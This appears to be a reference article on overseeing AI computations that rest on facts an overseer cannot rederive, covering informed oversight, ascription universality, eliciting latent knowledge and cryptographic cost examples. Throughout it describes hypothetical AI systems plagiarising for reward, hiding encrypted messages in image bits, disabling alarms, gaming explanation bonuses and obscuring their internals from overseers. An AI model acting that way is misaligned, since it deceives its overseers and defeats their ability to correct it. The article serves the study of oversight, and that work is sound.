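# Computations that rest on facts an overseer cannot rederive: hash preimages, factorisations, memorised data and expensive searches

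## What does it mean to oversee a computation by understanding its reasons, and which facts make that hard?

Overseeing an AI system means judging what it does, for example by scoring its answers during training, approving or refusing its actions in use, or deciding whether it should keep running. The overseer is the person, team or system that judges, and the target computation (C) is the program or trained model being judged. The overseer can judge C by its outputs alone, or can also try to find out why C produced them and take those reasons into account.

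Several proposals in AI safety depend on the more demanding kind of oversight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined one version in 2019, called ascription universality. It roughly requires the overseer to know at least as much as anyone could reasonably say the computation C knows. Here, C "knows" a fact if its behaviour depends on that fact, whether or not C has anything like a mind. Some computations seem to make this kind of oversight impossible because they rest on facts that no overseer could rederive. The clearest examples come from cryptography, though the worry began with a more ordinary case.

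### The informed oversight problem

In 2016 Christiano used plagiarism as an example. Someone asks a system for an original essay, and it returns a reworked copy of an existing one, which looks original to every reader who doesn't know which texts it drew on. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar example with novels. A system that is less intelligent than a human by many measures runs a published novel through a simple rewriting scheme, so that a text search finds nothing. A reader with both books open would see the copying, so the human lacks only the title of the original. Taylor and colleagues credit Christiano with the general point that being cleverer than the system is not enough, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

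The informed oversight problem is how to ensure that the overseer has all the information C has that bears on how good C's output is. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the problem using a strong agent B that oversees a weak agent A. A produces an output y, and B gives it a reward B(y). The output's true value, by B's own standards, is U(y). If B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as A could make, then A does best by doing what B wants. If A used a fact that B lacks, B(y) and U(y) can differ.

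Suppose an honest essay is worth 6 and a copied one 0. An overseer who can't spot the copying gives the honest essay 6 and the copied one 9, because the copied prose is better. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system towards whatever earned more reward, so here it teaches the system to copy, and more training makes the problem worse.

This is why some researchers thought reward-based training needed a solution. One hope at the time was the "approval-directed" agent, which takes the actions its overseer would rate most highly. As Taylor and colleagues point out, the plan assumes that a smarter agent with time to deliberate can adequately oversee a simpler one, and plagiarism is a counterexample. The stakes are low for essays, but the same problem can arise in a system that defends a computer network and earns reward whenever its overseer sees no attack. Disabling the alarm earns as much as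 stopping the intruder, and an overseer who cannot interpret the traffic cannot tell the bits that disable the alarm from any others.

An overseer could give a low score to any action it doesn't understand, but many useful actions work for reasons that are hard to discover. A system trained this way would never take them, so it would lose out to systems whose developers were less careful. Accepting an action because similar ones turned out well would reintroduce the original gap, because the overseer would only know that those actions looked good to it. A stronger overseer might not have the missing facts either. Training runs through an enormous amount of data and leaves traces of it in the system's parameters, and an overseer who can read the same data might not extract the same regularities.

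According to Taylor and colleagues, Christiano suggested training the system to output a report along with each action. For an essay, the report would list the works the essay copies from or refers to. Taylor and colleagues thought it unclear what form such reports should take in general, because a format that exposes plagiarism may not cover other kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought of yet.

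Reports also help more in some cases than in others. Arbital gives the example of a system that fills in part of a sudoku, where the overseer wants to know whether the part extends to a full solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle itself, but if the puzzle has many solutions, its grid will probably not match the system's part. The system can instead provide its own complete grid. Reports help less with a system that draws pictures of cats and might be hiding encrypted messages in the lowest-order bits of each image, which ought to be random. Without the key, an encrypted message looks random too. A system that hid a message could prove it by revealing the message, but a system that hid nothing has no short proof of that. A comment under Arbital's page distinguishes cases with a short proof that the output is good from cases where the only short proof is that it is bad, which include plagiarism.

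### One-way functions, preimages, factors and certificates

An overseer who can't tell whether a text is plagiarised can always hope that a bigger library or a better search engine would help. Some cryptographic problems leave almost no such hope, and the gap between the computation an overseer can do and the computation they would need can be quantified.

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to run backwards. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but hash functions are the usual candidates. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, takes an input of practically any length and returns a 256-bit string, which is always the same for the same input. An input that produces a given output is called a preimage of that output. Computing the output from an input takes a tiny fraction of a second.

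Factoring a number, which means finding the primes that multiply to give it, is similarly much harder than multiplying those primes together. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes one step, but someone who starts from 8,051 and tries the primes in order reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still trivial, but no method now in practical use can feasibly recover them from the product. The RSA cryptosystem relies on this difficulty. Its public key contains a large number N, and anyone who has N's two prime factors can read messages meant for the key's owner.

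A certificate is a piece of data that makes a claim easy to check, though the certificate itself can be very hard to find. The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate for the claim that 8,051 has a prime factor ending in 3. A preimage is a certificate for the claim that some input hashes to a given string, and the completed sudoku grid is a certificate for the claim that the partial grid has a solution.

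Such facts can also be very easy to create if one starts with the answer. Anyone can pick two large primes and multiply them, or pick a random string and hash it, and within a second have factors or a preimage that nobody else can recover. So a weak program can contain a fact that a far stronger overseer could never rederive.

### What it costs to rederive such a fact

A 256-bit output can take 2^256 values, about 1.2 × 10^77. If the best available method is to try inputs one by one, each try succeeds with probability 1 in 2^256, so the search needs about 2^256 tries on average. A machine that computed 10^21 hashes a second would take about 4 × 10^48 years.

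That figure assumes the overseer has no idea what the input looks like. In November 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted a hash of the title of an unpublished paper, made with the related function SHA3, so that he could later prove he had seen it. According to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), Michael Debono posted a sixteen-word title with the same hash less than an hour later. The outlet is not a strong source, but anyone can recompute the hash. Nobody could try 2^256 strings in an hour, but plausible titles for a paper in a known field are a vastly smaller set, and testing each guess takes very little computation.

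Factoring records come from the RSA challenge numbers, which cryptographers published in 1991 as targets. The last record with a computing time given in core-years (one processor core running for one year) is RSA-250, a number of 250 decimal digits, or 829 bits, factored in 2020. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (2020) puts the total at roughly 2,700 core-years, of which 2,450 went on sieving, the stage that collects useful numerical relations. On the 2.1 GHz reference processor, the total comes to about 2 × 10^20 clock cycles. Trying every prime of up to 125 digits would also factor the number, but it would take around 10^122 divisions, and the difference is due to better algorithms.

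Two larger challenge numbers were factored in September 2026, both on graphics processors (GPUs), whose hours do not convert directly into core-years. RSA-260, which is 862 bits long, took about 4,900 GPU-days, or 13 GPU-years. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the equivalent cost at about $414,000. Then Stephen Weis, a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, factored the 896-bit RSA-896, the largest factored publicly so far. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reports that this took ten days, up to 2,048 GPUs and about 30 GPU-years. AI coding tools helped with the engineering in both cases, but both used an old algorithm, the general number field sieve.

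RSA-2048, a common size for keys in use, is a different matter. The usual heuristic for the sieve's running time is

exp( (64/9)^(1/3) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3) ),

ignoring lower-order terms. By that formula a 2,048-bit number costs about 3 × 10^10 times as much as an 896-bit one, which would mean something like 10^12 GPU-years. The dropped terms could move this by a good deal, but not to anything a person could pay for.

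A large quantum computer would make factoring much easier. Shor's algorithm, from 1994, uses the fact that when the powers of a number g are divided by N, the remainders repeat with some period, and the factors of N can usually be calculated from that period. For example, the powers of 2 divided by 15 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1 before repeating, so the period is 4. Half of that is 2, and the numbers on either side of 2² = 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Finding the period is the hard part for an ordinary computer.

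In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google Quantum AI and a co-author estimated that RSA-2048 would take eight hours on 20 million noisy qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, brought this down to less than a million qubits and less than a week, on the same hardware assumptions. Estimates from 2026 go lower by changing the hardware:

- *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) gives fewer than 100,000 qubits for a run of a month, or 139,000 for a week.
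- *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, using "cat" qubits, a design that suppresses one of the two main types of error.
- *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives the count in its title as a minimum for attacks of this kind, with much longer running times for RSA-2048 than for the elliptic-curve keys it also considers.

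All of these numbers are estimates for machines that do not exist yet. They do not form a single downward trend, and for that reason *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) leaves such estimates out of its historical comparison. It also notes that Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, which may make the device harder to build well than a larger, simpler one.

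"Cannot rederive", then, always means "cannot rederive on this budget, by known methods, with this much prior knowledge of the answer". For example, an overseer with half a million dollars can recover the factors of RSA-260, which is out of reach on a laptop. Known methods also change. In December 2026, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, though without an immediate and widespread threat to them. One result that Anthropic published that week concerns lattice-based encryption, a newer family designed to withstand quantum computers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) quotes one unnamed researcher who found the result theoretically surprising, and also reports that the attack does not affect RSA and would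 need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Cryptographic cases are useful for thinking about oversight because whoever sets up the example can choose how far the problem exceeds the overseer's resources, using a number of 2,048 or 20,000 bits if 896 bits is within reach.

### Four things an overseer may want to know

It is easy to slide from "the overseer cannot rederive this fact" to "the overseer cannot understand this computation". Whether that follows depends on what the overseer wants to know, and there are at least four candidates. (The list is this reference's own and not a standard one.)

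- What rule does the computation follow?
- Is the fact it uses true?
- Where did the fact come from?
- What else could the computation do with the fact?

Take a program that stores the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number N, which is part of an encryption key, and on request prints the last digit of the smaller factor. An overseer can learn this rule from the code in a minute, and can check the factors with one multiplication and a quick test that both are prime. But the code doesn't show where the factors came from. The programmer may have chosen the primes and multiplied them to make N, stolen them from the key's owner, or found a way of factoring that nobody else has, and the stored digits would be identical in all three cases. With a few more lines of code, this apparently harmless program could also use the factors to decrypt the key owner's messages.

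Now suppose the programmer deletes the factors and stores only the answer, 7. The rule becomes even simpler (print 7), and there is less for anyone to misuse. But without the certificate, the overseer has no known way to tell whether 7 is right when N is this large.

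## What do universality-style definitions require of the overseer?

A definition that requires an overseer to know everything a program knows must first specify what the program knows, which is awkward even for a program that only prints 7. Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, defines ascription universality by ascribing one set of beliefs to the overseer and another to the target computation, then comparing them.

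### Reading beliefs off the overseer and the computation

The overseer in the definition is a question-answering system, A, and its beliefs are defined as the answers it gives. If A replies "probably, though it's hard to be sure" to a question about prime numbers, that is its belief. The questions and answers are in a fixed language L, such as English with arbitrarily long compound terms. Christiano points out that this method would miss the beliefs of a Spanish speaker, or of anyone who answered dishonestly. He accepts it for A because people who rely on A as an overseer need the beliefs that A will report.

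The target computation C may give false answers or none at all, so Christiano allows many ways of reading beliefs off it, which he calls ascription procedures. His main examples are:

- **Its answers.** Someone puts questions to C in a suitable encoding and takes the answers as its beliefs, or asks what beliefs about hidden facts would explain those answers.
- **What it optimises.** Someone shows a chess program a position, assumes that it is trying to win, and works out what it must believe about the position to have chosen its move.
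- **What its behaviour depends on.** C outputs 1 when given 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, so C "knows" that 113,327 is prime.

One can also apply a procedure to a single part of C, or to C under particular conditions. A system that answers differently in English and Spanish could have two sets of beliefs.

Dependence captures cryptographic facts best, but it is hard to make precise. The number 113,327 is necessarily prime, so "would have output 0 if it had been composite" describes an impossible situation. Christiano was not sure that anyone could make such statements precise. However, nobody has to run these procedures, because they serve only to define how much A has to know.

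### How one set of beliefs dominates another

No overseer A could be more accurate than C on every question, so a definition of "A is better informed than C" cannot require this. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, then sees a satellite picture of clear sky and lowers her forecast to 30%. If it rains anyway, the picture made her forecast worse, even though she was better informed. Christiano also had no usable definition of knowledge or justified belief, so he compared A's beliefs with C's from the standpoint of an outside judge, 𝔼.

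From that standpoint, beliefs 𝔼¹ dominate beliefs 𝔼² if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ.

X is any bounded quantity, such as a number that is 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. 𝔼[X] is the judge's estimate of X, and 𝔼¹[X] is the estimate of the party that is supposed to be better informed. Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is information about what 𝔼¹ and the other party, 𝔼², believe, and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side is therefore the judge's estimate of X after learning this information, and the right side is what the judge then expects 𝔼¹'s estimate to be. If the judge learns that 𝔼¹ puts X at about x and 𝔼² puts it at about y, the right side is about x, so the judge must also expect X to be about x, whatever y is.

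In a small example, Ana and Ben forecast the weather. Ana reads a barometer and a satellite picture, while Ben reads only the barometer. The four combinations of readings are equally common, and the judge knows everything in the table except today's readings.

| Barometer | Satellite picture | Chance of rain | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Cloud | 90% | 90% | 60% |
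| Falling | Clear | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Steady | Cloud | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Steady | Clear | 10% | 10% | 30% |

If the judge hears that Ana says 30% and Ben says 60%, the judge puts the chance of rain at 30%. If the judge hears only that Ben says 60%, the barometer must be falling, so the chance of rain is 60%. Ana's forecast is then either 90% or 30%, and its average is also 60%. If the judge hears only that Ana's forecast is lower than Ben's, the picture must be clear, and the chance of rain and Ana's average forecast are both 20%. The two sides of the equation are equal whatever the judge learns about the forecasts, so Ana dominates Ben on the question of rain.

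Without her barometer, Ana forecasts 70% when she sees cloud and 20% when she sees clear sky. She is still the better forecaster on average, with a mean squared error of 0.185 against Ben's 0.225. But if the judge hears 70% from her and 60% from Ben, the sky must be cloudy and the barometer falling, which means a 90% chance of rain. The left side of the equation is 0.9 and the right side is 0.7, so she no longer dominates him. In the same way, an overseer could fail to dominate a program that holds the factors of one number, even if the overseer is better informed about everything else.

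The word "nice" restricts what the judge can learn. Christiano wants Φ to be simple to define and "open", which roughly means that it concerns finitely many estimates and never specifies any of them to infinite precision. Without some such limit, quantities that refer to the estimates cause paradoxes. Let X be 1 if Ana's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A judge who learned her exact estimate would know X and know that she was wrong, but one who learned only that her estimate was close to one half could still expect X to be about one half. Christiano thought the condition was roughly right but was not certain that it was exactly right.

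### Lucky guesses and hard-coded answers

On days when the barometer is falling and the picture is clear, Ana, who has both instruments, forecasts a 30% chance of rain and Ben forecasts 60%. It rains on three such days in ten, and when it does, Ben's forecast is closer. This does not count against Ana, because a judge who heard both forecasts in the morning would have chosen hers. In a comment under his post, Christiano accepts that in oversight, likewise, C will sometimes get "epistemically lucky" by making an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be right, and will sometimes trick A that way.

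A lucky guess can become something A has to know if the program that made it was selected for being right. Suppose a password consists of 20 random bits, and 1,048,576 programs each contain a different guess at it. One of them is right, but the judge gives each guess about one chance in a million, so A doesn't have to know which. If someone then tries every program and keeps the one that opens the lock, there is good reason to trust its guess. Christiano proposes applying the definition to the whole process, including the selection, so that A has to dominate the search as well as the program it produced.

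For the same reason, dominance depends on how a computation arrives at its beliefs. Christiano notes that two computations can give identical estimates while the judge trusts only one of them, because that one derived its estimate and the other has it hard-coded. The judge may treat the hard-coded estimate as a wild guess even if it is correct.

The program that prints 7 as the last digit of a secret prime factor is an example of this. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so a judge who knows nothing about the program's history would give 7 about one chance in four, whatever the program prints. The version that stores both factors deserves much more trust, because the judge can check them. If the judge learns that the programmer copied the 7 from the factors before deleting them, the answer deserves trust again, but the overseer then has to dominate the larger computation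 that includes the programmer's work.

### Why the overseer grows with the computation

Computations can have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs, so no fixed overseer A could dominate them all. Christiano therefore defines universality for a family of overseers, A[C], whose resources grow with the complexity of the computation C. The family is ascription universal, relative to a judge 𝔼 and a language L, if for every C, A[C]'s answers dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C.

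He wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. He modelled this on the universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown. For some of his candidate overseers, he stated the goal as a budget of kn for A against n for C, where k is a constant greater than 1. If k were 3, A would get three thousand steps to oversee a computation of one thousand. This limit is tight when C relies on stored facts. Looking up a prime factor takes almost no computation, so A's allowance is also tiny, however much computation it would take to find the factor from scratch.

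Most of the candidates build on two proposals, debate and HCH. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined arrangement in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of the same arrangement, which can consult further copies.

Christiano considered both an idealised and a practical version of universality. The idealised version assumes perfect optimisation, for example debaters who always find the best argument, and A[C] then depends only on how complex C is. One of his idealised candidates uses HCH to compute two functions, Info and Answer:

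a* = argmax Info(a, Q), and A[C](Q) = Answer(Q, a*).

Info scores how useful a piece of advice a would be for answering question Q. A perfect optimiser finds the best advice, a*, among strings about as long as C's description, and Answer uses a* to answer Q. If Q is about the factors of a 2,048-bit number and C stores them, a string of that length can also hold the factors, and the optimiser can supply them without doing any factoring. The idealised version therefore ignores the computation needed to rederive cryptographic facts.

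A real optimiser cannot do this, so the practical version gives A[C] the computation C as a hint. The debaters might read a transcript of C, or share weights and activations with a neural network throughout its training. HCH might use interpretability tools to work out what a network's internals represent. If C stores the factors, A no longer has to find them by factoring, but it still has to recognise them.

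Christiano expected a practical scheme to fail unless its idealised counterpart was universal. He thought none of his practical candidates was plausible without some further mechanism. Even the idealised ones seemed to him to need limits on what their human participants could read, because a person given arbitrarily complex inputs may behave badly.

### Universal from whose point of view?

Universality is relative to the judge. If Φ always holds, the dominance condition reduces to 𝔼[X] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X]] for every X, so the judge's estimate must match what the judge expects A to say. This means A must know every fact the judge knows. Christiano's example is that, from his point of view, a debate he judges might be universal, but a debate Alice judges could be universal only if he believed that she knew everything he knows.

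One commenter asked what happens if X is a random number that only the judge has thought of. A has no way to match the judge's estimate, so the equation fails, although this seems to have nothing to do with whether A is a good overseer. The commenter proposed a weaker condition:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

The weaker condition requires only that, once the judge has heard A's estimate of X, nothing else about the two sets of beliefs changes the judge's estimate. Christiano replied with a counterexample. Suppose the judge knows that a bit Y is 1, and A doesn't know Y. A knows two quantities that are hard to estimate, Z[0] = 10 and Z[1] = 20, and the judge knows neither. Let X be Z[Y]. A considers both values of Y equally likely, so it estimates X at 15. If the judge then learns that A puts Z[1] at 20, the judge concludes that X is 20. The extra information has changed the judge's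 estimate, so the weaker condition fails too.

Universality means that a judge *expects* A to cope with C, and the judge could be wrong. Christiano thought this was enough for his purpose, because people worry about AI safety when they expect something bad to happen, and a technique that removes that expectation addresses the worry. The expectation is also demanding. For example, if C designs a computer with a hidden backdoor that would really work, A[C] has to know about the backdoor.

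The commenter was less comfortable with judges who know less than the reader, though these might be the only judges simple enough for a proof. A judge who knew little chemistry might be satisfied with an AI system that was about to cause an obvious chemical disaster. Christiano replied that such a judge's approval should still be good news overall, but he agreed that the dependence on a judge came from a deficiency in the definition. He hoped a better definition would work directly with justified belief, though he thought philosophers had not made enough progress on that notion despite studying it at length.

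### Which readings of a computation are reasonable?

The definition requires A to dominate every "reasonable" reading of C, but Christiano never says exactly which readings count as reasonable. He calls this the most informal step in the post. His guiding idea is that the ascription procedure must not do "the hard work" itself.

A program that prints the whole numbers in order will, if it runs for long enough, print the smaller prime factor of any number N. Someone could say that the program believes this particular number is a factor of N, but they would have to factor N themselves to pick it out of the list. The knowledge would come from that factoring rather than from the program, so the overseer, A, should not have to match it.

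In one less clear case, Christiano imagines a computation that simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. He assumes that some reasonable procedure would ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to the simulation, although its code mentions only atoms. Translating from atoms to people takes work, and the proviso does not specify how much of this work is allowed.

A more basic objection is that behaviour never determines beliefs. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had argued with Sören Mindermann that one cannot infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, even with a rule that favours simple explanations, because different combinations of goals and irrationality produce the same actions. A comment under Christiano's post applied the argument to beliefs. A chess program that gives up its queen may be trying to win and believe that the sacrifice works, or it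 may be trying to lose and believe that it doesn't. On this view, the interpreter chooses the program's beliefs rather than discovering them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a precise answer to how well one can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, but only under an explicit assumption about the agent.

In reply to another reader, who asked whether a program that converts image files believes that one format is better, Christiano says he does not assume there is any fact about what a program really believes. A has to dominate every reasonable reading of a program's beliefs at once, so nobody needs to decide whether the chess program was trying to win or to lose. Extra readings mostly don't make A's task harder. For example, an addition program could be said to have beliefs about what pleases God, but these carry no information,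 so the judge would have no reason to prefer them to A's. C is hard to dominate only because it can do work that makes its beliefs accurate.

This deals with the objection that there is no single correct reading, but it makes the definition depend more on the "hard work" proviso. If the proviso is too loose, A has to know the factors that the counting program will eventually print. If it is too strict, C may contain useful information that no permitted reading captures, and A could pass the test without knowing that information.

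### Does the overseer have to know why a method works?

Even if A has to match only those beliefs that the judge would trust, it can't ignore every method the judge doesn't understand. Christiano gives the example of a C that searches through simple programs for one that labels a training set of images correctly, and then runs it on a new image. The judge may have no idea how the program works, but its accuracy on the training set is a reason to trust it. A therefore has to know what the program implies about the new image, such as that it contains a curve typical of pictures of dogs.

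In the easiest case, the program that C finds reasons in explicit steps from general rules, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. A can test this rule on past data. Suppose it would predict Bob's lies correctly 80% of the time if true and 50% of the time if worthless, and it was right in 16 of 20 recorded cases. The data are then 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴ / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 47 times as likely if the rule is true. If A started with odds of 1 to 10 that the rule was true, it should now consider the rule about 83% likely to be true. A can then follow the program's steps and reach the same conclusions.

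Christiano's harder example is a forecasting method that fills in a large table of numbers to satisfy consistency rules and reads the forecast from one entry. There is a mathematical argument for why the method should work, but he doubts that A could use it. Finding the argument might be much harder than finding the method, and a version that people could follow might be much longer. Other good methods may have no clean argument behind them. A would instead have to infer from the forecasts' success that the method works, and search for a way to match the rest of the table to things in the world.

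On this account, A needs C's well-supported beliefs and grounds for trusting them, but not an explanation of why C's method succeeds. This is a weaker requirement than "understanding the computation" suggests, and the difference matters whenever the fact is available but the explanation is not. Christiano described this part of his argument as very speculative, and he was much more worried about methods that "just work" than about agents that design new agents by explicit reasoning.

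### Variants and successors

A month after Christiano's post, Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, described a system as ascription universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. This definition concerns the honesty of one system, while Christiano's compares two. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* illustrates the difference with a light-sensitive streetlight, whose only belief is whether it is dark outside. The streetlight shows that belief by switching on or off, so it seems to satisfy Hubinger's version, but it would be useless as an overseer. The post's tentative explanation is that Hubinger's version describes the system under oversight, which is easy to dominate if it states everything it believes.

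Hubinger considered what should count as a way of ascribing beliefs. Suppose a system deceives its programmers, and someone replaces it with a lookup table that gives the same deceptive outputs. The table does no reasoning, so an inspector who looked only for internal reasoning would find nothing wrong. Hubinger suggested that the definition should also count the beliefs of whatever helped to create the system. This could take a lot of extra work, because researchers who had made every part of a trained network transparent might still have to do the same for its training process. *Universality and the “Filter”* (2021), written under Hubinger's mentorship, refined universality further as the basis for a method of analysing the risks of a system's outputs.

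In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed a related problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to train C itself to report what it knows, including about things that its developers cannot observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a formal problem. They represent C's beliefs as a causal model, 𝓜ᴬ, which consists of variables, the causal links between them and their probabilities. C's answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every possible value ŷ,

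Pr(Y = y | what C observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what C observes),

with both probabilities taken from 𝓜ᴬ. An honest answer is thus the one that C considers most likely. Christiano's many reasonable readings have given way to a single set of beliefs, and the definition takes that set as given.

Friedl and colleagues then prove that rewarding good answers cannot guarantee honesty. In one of their examples, a system learns to say whether code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the system could learn either to report what it believes about the code or to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer, and a training method that has no preference between equally capable systems may produce either. If the engineer makes labelling mistakes in training that follow a learnable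 pattern, every fully capable system ends up predicting the engineer. The theorem for perfect labels doesn't give a probability of failure. It also doesn't rule out training methods that use a system's internals to tell the two policies apart. The practical version of universality gives A this kind of access.

The framework also assumes that everyone makes the best possible use of their model of the world, and it ignores the advantages of more computing power. Under that assumption, anyone who knew a 2,048-bit number would also know its factors.

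## What happens when an answer's quality depends on a hash preimage?

In his 2016 post on the informed oversight problem, Christiano gave a small mathematical model of plagiarism. He replaced the library with a function O that behaves much like a hash function, and measured effort only by the number of times someone evaluates O. Computer scientists call such a function an oracle and each evaluation a query.

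### The oracle model

The overseer gives an agent a string x, and the agent has to return a string y such that O(y) begins with x. O's outputs look random, so the honest method is to try values of y until one works. But O is built with a weakness that lets the agent choose any string z, write x twice after it, and return y = O(zxx), which also makes O(y) begin with x. The overseer considers these answers worthless, although they pass the same test as good ones. They correspond to the copied essay, and z corresponds to the title of the book it came from.

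Suppose x has 16 bits, z has 128 and y has 160. A random y passes the test about one time in 2^16, or 65,536, which gives these costs:

| Task | Queries |
|---|---|
| Find an answer by honest search | about 65,000 on average |
| Produce an answer by the shortcut | 1 |
| Check that O(y) begins with x | 1 |
| Expose a shortcut answer without knowing z | up to 2^128 |
| Expose a shortcut answer, given z | 1 |

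Of the 2^160 possible answers, about 2^144 pass. The shortcut produces only 2^128 of these, one for each z, so about one passing answer in 65,000 is worthless. An agent that searched at random would almost never give one of these worthless answers.

Training changes this, because it selects strategies by their scores. With 1,000 queries per answer, honest search finds a passing y about 1.5% of the time, while the shortcut always finds one. With a million queries the two would score equally well, but the reward still wouldn't favour honest search, and even a tiny penalty on computation would favour the shortcut. If training finds the high-scoring strategy that uses the least computation, the agent will give a worthless answer every time.

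Ordinary hash functions have no known weakness of this kind, but the overseer's difficulty doesn't depend on one. Arbital gives two variants that use a standard hash such as SHA-256. In one, an answer is good only if it is the hash of some string beginning with 111, and the agent can prove this by revealing the string. In the other, an answer is good only if it is *not* the hash of any short string beginning with 111. An agent that picks its answer at random, as it is supposed to, has nothing to reveal as proof. In this second variant, as in Christiano's model and the case of the cat pictures that might hide messages, only cheating has a short proof.

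### What a larger budget buys the overseer

Exposing the shortcut requires finding a preimage of y. Dang's (2012) guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, reported no known short cuts for finding preimages with the standard hash functions. The preimage has 160 bits, but the overseer already knows the last 32 are xx, which leaves 128 to search.

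If the agent makes one query per answer and the overseer makes 2^80 (about 10^24), the overseer's chance of finding z is 2^80 divided by 2^128, or about one in 280 trillion. A machine that made 10^21 queries a second would need about 11 billion years to try every z. If the agent was honest, the overseer has to try them all, because it can clear y only by ruling out every z.

Shortcut answers and honest ones look equally random, so examining y more closely doesn't help the overseer tell them apart. If the overseer thinks the agent is as likely to have cheated as to have searched, its best estimate of the value of any passing answer is about half the value of a good one. It can lower its scores to match, but that lowers the scores of honest answers too.

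So an overseer with a vastly larger budget can still miss the one fact that matters. This conclusion assumes that the overseer sees only x and y, not how the agent got from one to the other. The gap in the original example is also smaller than these numbers suggest. Searching a library of ten million books takes ten million comparisons, or about 2^23, so an overseer worried about plagiarism could close much of the gap by buying more computing power.

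### Reading the agent's queries

The obvious repair, which works within the model, is to let the overseer read the agent's list of queries. If the agent took the shortcut, zxx is on the list. The overseer repeats that one query, gets y, and knows that the answer is worthless. An honest agent's list has some 65,000 entries, but the overseer only has to look for one that ends in xx and produces y.

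It is harder to apply outside the model, where no oracle keeps a list. A real agent would compute the hash itself. If the agent is a neural network, its weights may not show where the computation happens or which numbers make up z.

The list also covers only one run. Since x has 16 bits, there are 65,536 possible questions, and someone could work out a shortcut answer to each in advance. The table of answers would take 1.3 megabytes, and an agent that looked up its answers would make no queries. To find z, the overseer would need a record of the computation that built the table.

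Christiano's post also gives a general reason why reading a program can fail. The program may be obfuscated, meaning that someone has rewritten it so that it behaves as before but an overseer cannot understand its code.

### Asking for an explanation

As another repair, Christiano considered training a separate system to explain the agent's answers. In the model, the overseer can reward this explainer reliably, because testing a proposed z takes one query. But an explainer that sees only x and y has to guess z, and each guess succeeds with probability 2^-128, so it would never earn a reward to learn from.

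An explainer with access to the agent's internals could do better if it can sometimes find z in them. But when it does not report a z, the overseer still cannot tell whether the answer is honest or the explainer has failed to find z. And if the agent's score falls whenever the explainer succeeds, training rewards the agent for making its internals harder to read.

The agent already knows z, so the overseer could instead reward the agent for explaining itself. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for an answer that looks good, 0 for an answer the overseer knows is worthless, and a bonus for revealing z.

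- With a bonus of 0.5, the agent earns 1 by taking the shortcut and keeping quiet, and 0.5 by taking it and revealing z. It keeps quiet.
- With a bonus of 2, it earns 2 by taking the shortcut and revealing z. Honest search earns only 1, because an honest agent has no z to reveal. The agent now gives worthless answers because they come with such informative explanations.

William Saunders, who wrote two responses to Christiano's post, describes both failures in general terms. His *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* proposes an overseer that learns from past explanations. It uses them to score each new answer before reading the explanation that comes with it, and it rewards an explanation only if it contains something new. An agent that finds a way to deceive the overseer then does best to use it once and confess in the explanation, because it is rewarded for both the answer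 and the explanation. If it tries the same trick again, the overseer recognises it and the agent gets little reward.

This could work for plagiarism if the agent's confession describes a rewriting scheme that the overseer can look for in other essays. It doesn't work in the oracle model, where the overseer knew the general form of the trick from the start. Learning one z lets the overseer reject one answer but reveals nothing about the other 2^128 − 1. Each new z is new information, so the agent can collect both rewards for worthless answers indefinitely.

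Saunders acknowledges that the proposal fails if the agent cannot explain a deception in a way that generalises. He adds that an agent may learn to deceive some time before it learns to explain the deception well, and that training will be difficult if each kind of explanation earns a reward only once.

### Making the agent answer at random

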